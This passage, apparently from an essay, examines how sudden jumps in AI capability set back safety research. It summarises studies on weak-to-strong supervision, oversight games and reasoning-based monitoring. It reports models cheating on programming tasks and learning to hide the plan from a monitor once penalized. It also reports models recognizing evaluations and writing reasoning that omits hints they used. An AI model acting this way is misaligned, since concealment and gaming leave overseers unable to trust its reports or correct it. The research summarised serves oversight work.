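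Even a moderate jump could therefore prevent a lot of research. Suppose that 100 people work on safety now, that their number doubles every two years, and that dangerous AI is six years away. They would do about 2,020 person-years of work before it arrives. If a jump removes two of the six years, they would do only about 870. Losing a third of the time removes 57% of the work because the field is largest in the last years.

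This calculation assumes that the field keeps growing at the same rate, but an alarming advance can attract more people to it. Days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the threat AI might pose to humanity. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) argues that mathematicians can see how fast AI is progressing without relying on what AI companies tell them. But signing a letter isn't research, and newcomers need months or years to become useful.

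Events since 2022 look more like Shlegeris's gradual case. Large AI companies employ many safety researchers and have found deception and cheating in models that couldn't yet cause a catastrophe. But a company's methods may suit the models it already has, so a jump late in a gradual takeoff could still leave many researchers with methods that don't suit the new models.

### Whether safety methods work on stronger models

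Researchers can study how people might supervise a more capable future system by letting a weak model stand in for people and a stronger one for the system. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model at about the level of GPT-2. With their best method, GPT-4 usually performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was much better than the weak model but well short of GPT-4's full ability.

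*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examined how oversight fails as the system being overseen grows stronger than its overseer, using four games that included a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. When the overseer was 400 Elo points weaker, its estimated success rate was 52% in debate but only 9% to 14% in the other three games. One proposed remedy is a chain in which people check a slightly stronger model, which checks a stronger one, and so on. A sudden jump in capability could leave this chain without the intermediate models it needs.

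A stronger model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from ordinary use, would correctly tell which was the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A method that looks reliable on a model too weak to recognize a test could give false reassurance about its successor.

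Some defenses carried over with little change when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described filters that examine what users ask and what a model answers. The company developed them on a model that didn't use long reasoning, then deployed similar filters with Claude Opus 4, which did. Filters depend more on what an answer contains than on how the model reached it, although a more capable model may find ways to disguise that content.

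Developers rebuilt other methods, including how they train models to refuse dangerous requests. Earlier models had learned to do this mainly from examples of good answers. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI described training its reasoning models to recall written safety rules and apply them before answering. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, had more difficulty. Many of their tools explain how a model chooses its next word, but a reasoning model may write thousands of words before answering. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how much a given sentence in a model's reasoning changed the final answer, by having the model restart its reasoning from that sentence many times.

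The shift also gave researchers written reasoning to examine. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a weaker model, look for cheating by a stronger reasoning model on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. This result is more hopeful than the one for oversight games, probably because the stronger model wasn't hiding its reasoning. When the researchers penalized that model for openly planning to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning the plan.

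Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was 39%. In July 2025, researchers from several leading companies and institutes called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity, since future models might reason in ways that people can't read. The jump to reasoning models happened to help with oversight, but the next jump could remove that benefit.

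Advance knowledge helped OpenAI's staff, who could develop new safety training before the public had seen a reasoning model. The company didn't show users the full reasoning of its first models, so most outsiders had little to study until Alibaba and DeepSeek released open reasoning models between November 2024 and January 2025. The delay was short, at two to four months, but it affected the people most independent of the companies.

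### How long the disorientation lasted

The times below are judgments, since none of these fields has an agreed date on which it recovered.

| Field | Event | Time to a new way of working | Next major advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | ChatGPT, November 2022 | About a year | GPT-4, less than 4 months later |
| Mathematics | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Still unsettled in November | OpenAI's October papers, 4 weeks later |
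| AI safety | Reasoning models, September 2024 | 6 to 10 months | Mythos Preview, 19 months later |

Only safety research had a new way of working before the next advance, and the choice of events makes it look more successful than it was. Reasoning models kept improving throughout those 19 months, so researchers often tested methods on systems that companies were about to replace. The evidence also differs between fields. Language research has a survey of expectations but only anecdotes about the disruption itself. In mathematics, counts of disclosures measure a change in behavior, while signatures measure discontent only among people who chose to sign. Safety research has controlled experiments on methods, but apparently no survey of how many researchers dropped projects or changed direction.

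Access to the new system seems to have mattered more to researchers' recovery than the size of the surprise did. Protein researchers mostly built on AlphaFold 2 after DeepMind published its code, and language researchers regained some independence once they had open models. Mathematicians can check a Lean proof without seeing the system that found it. Safety researchers have no comparable substitute for access, because a method that works on last year's open model may fail on one that only its developer can examine.
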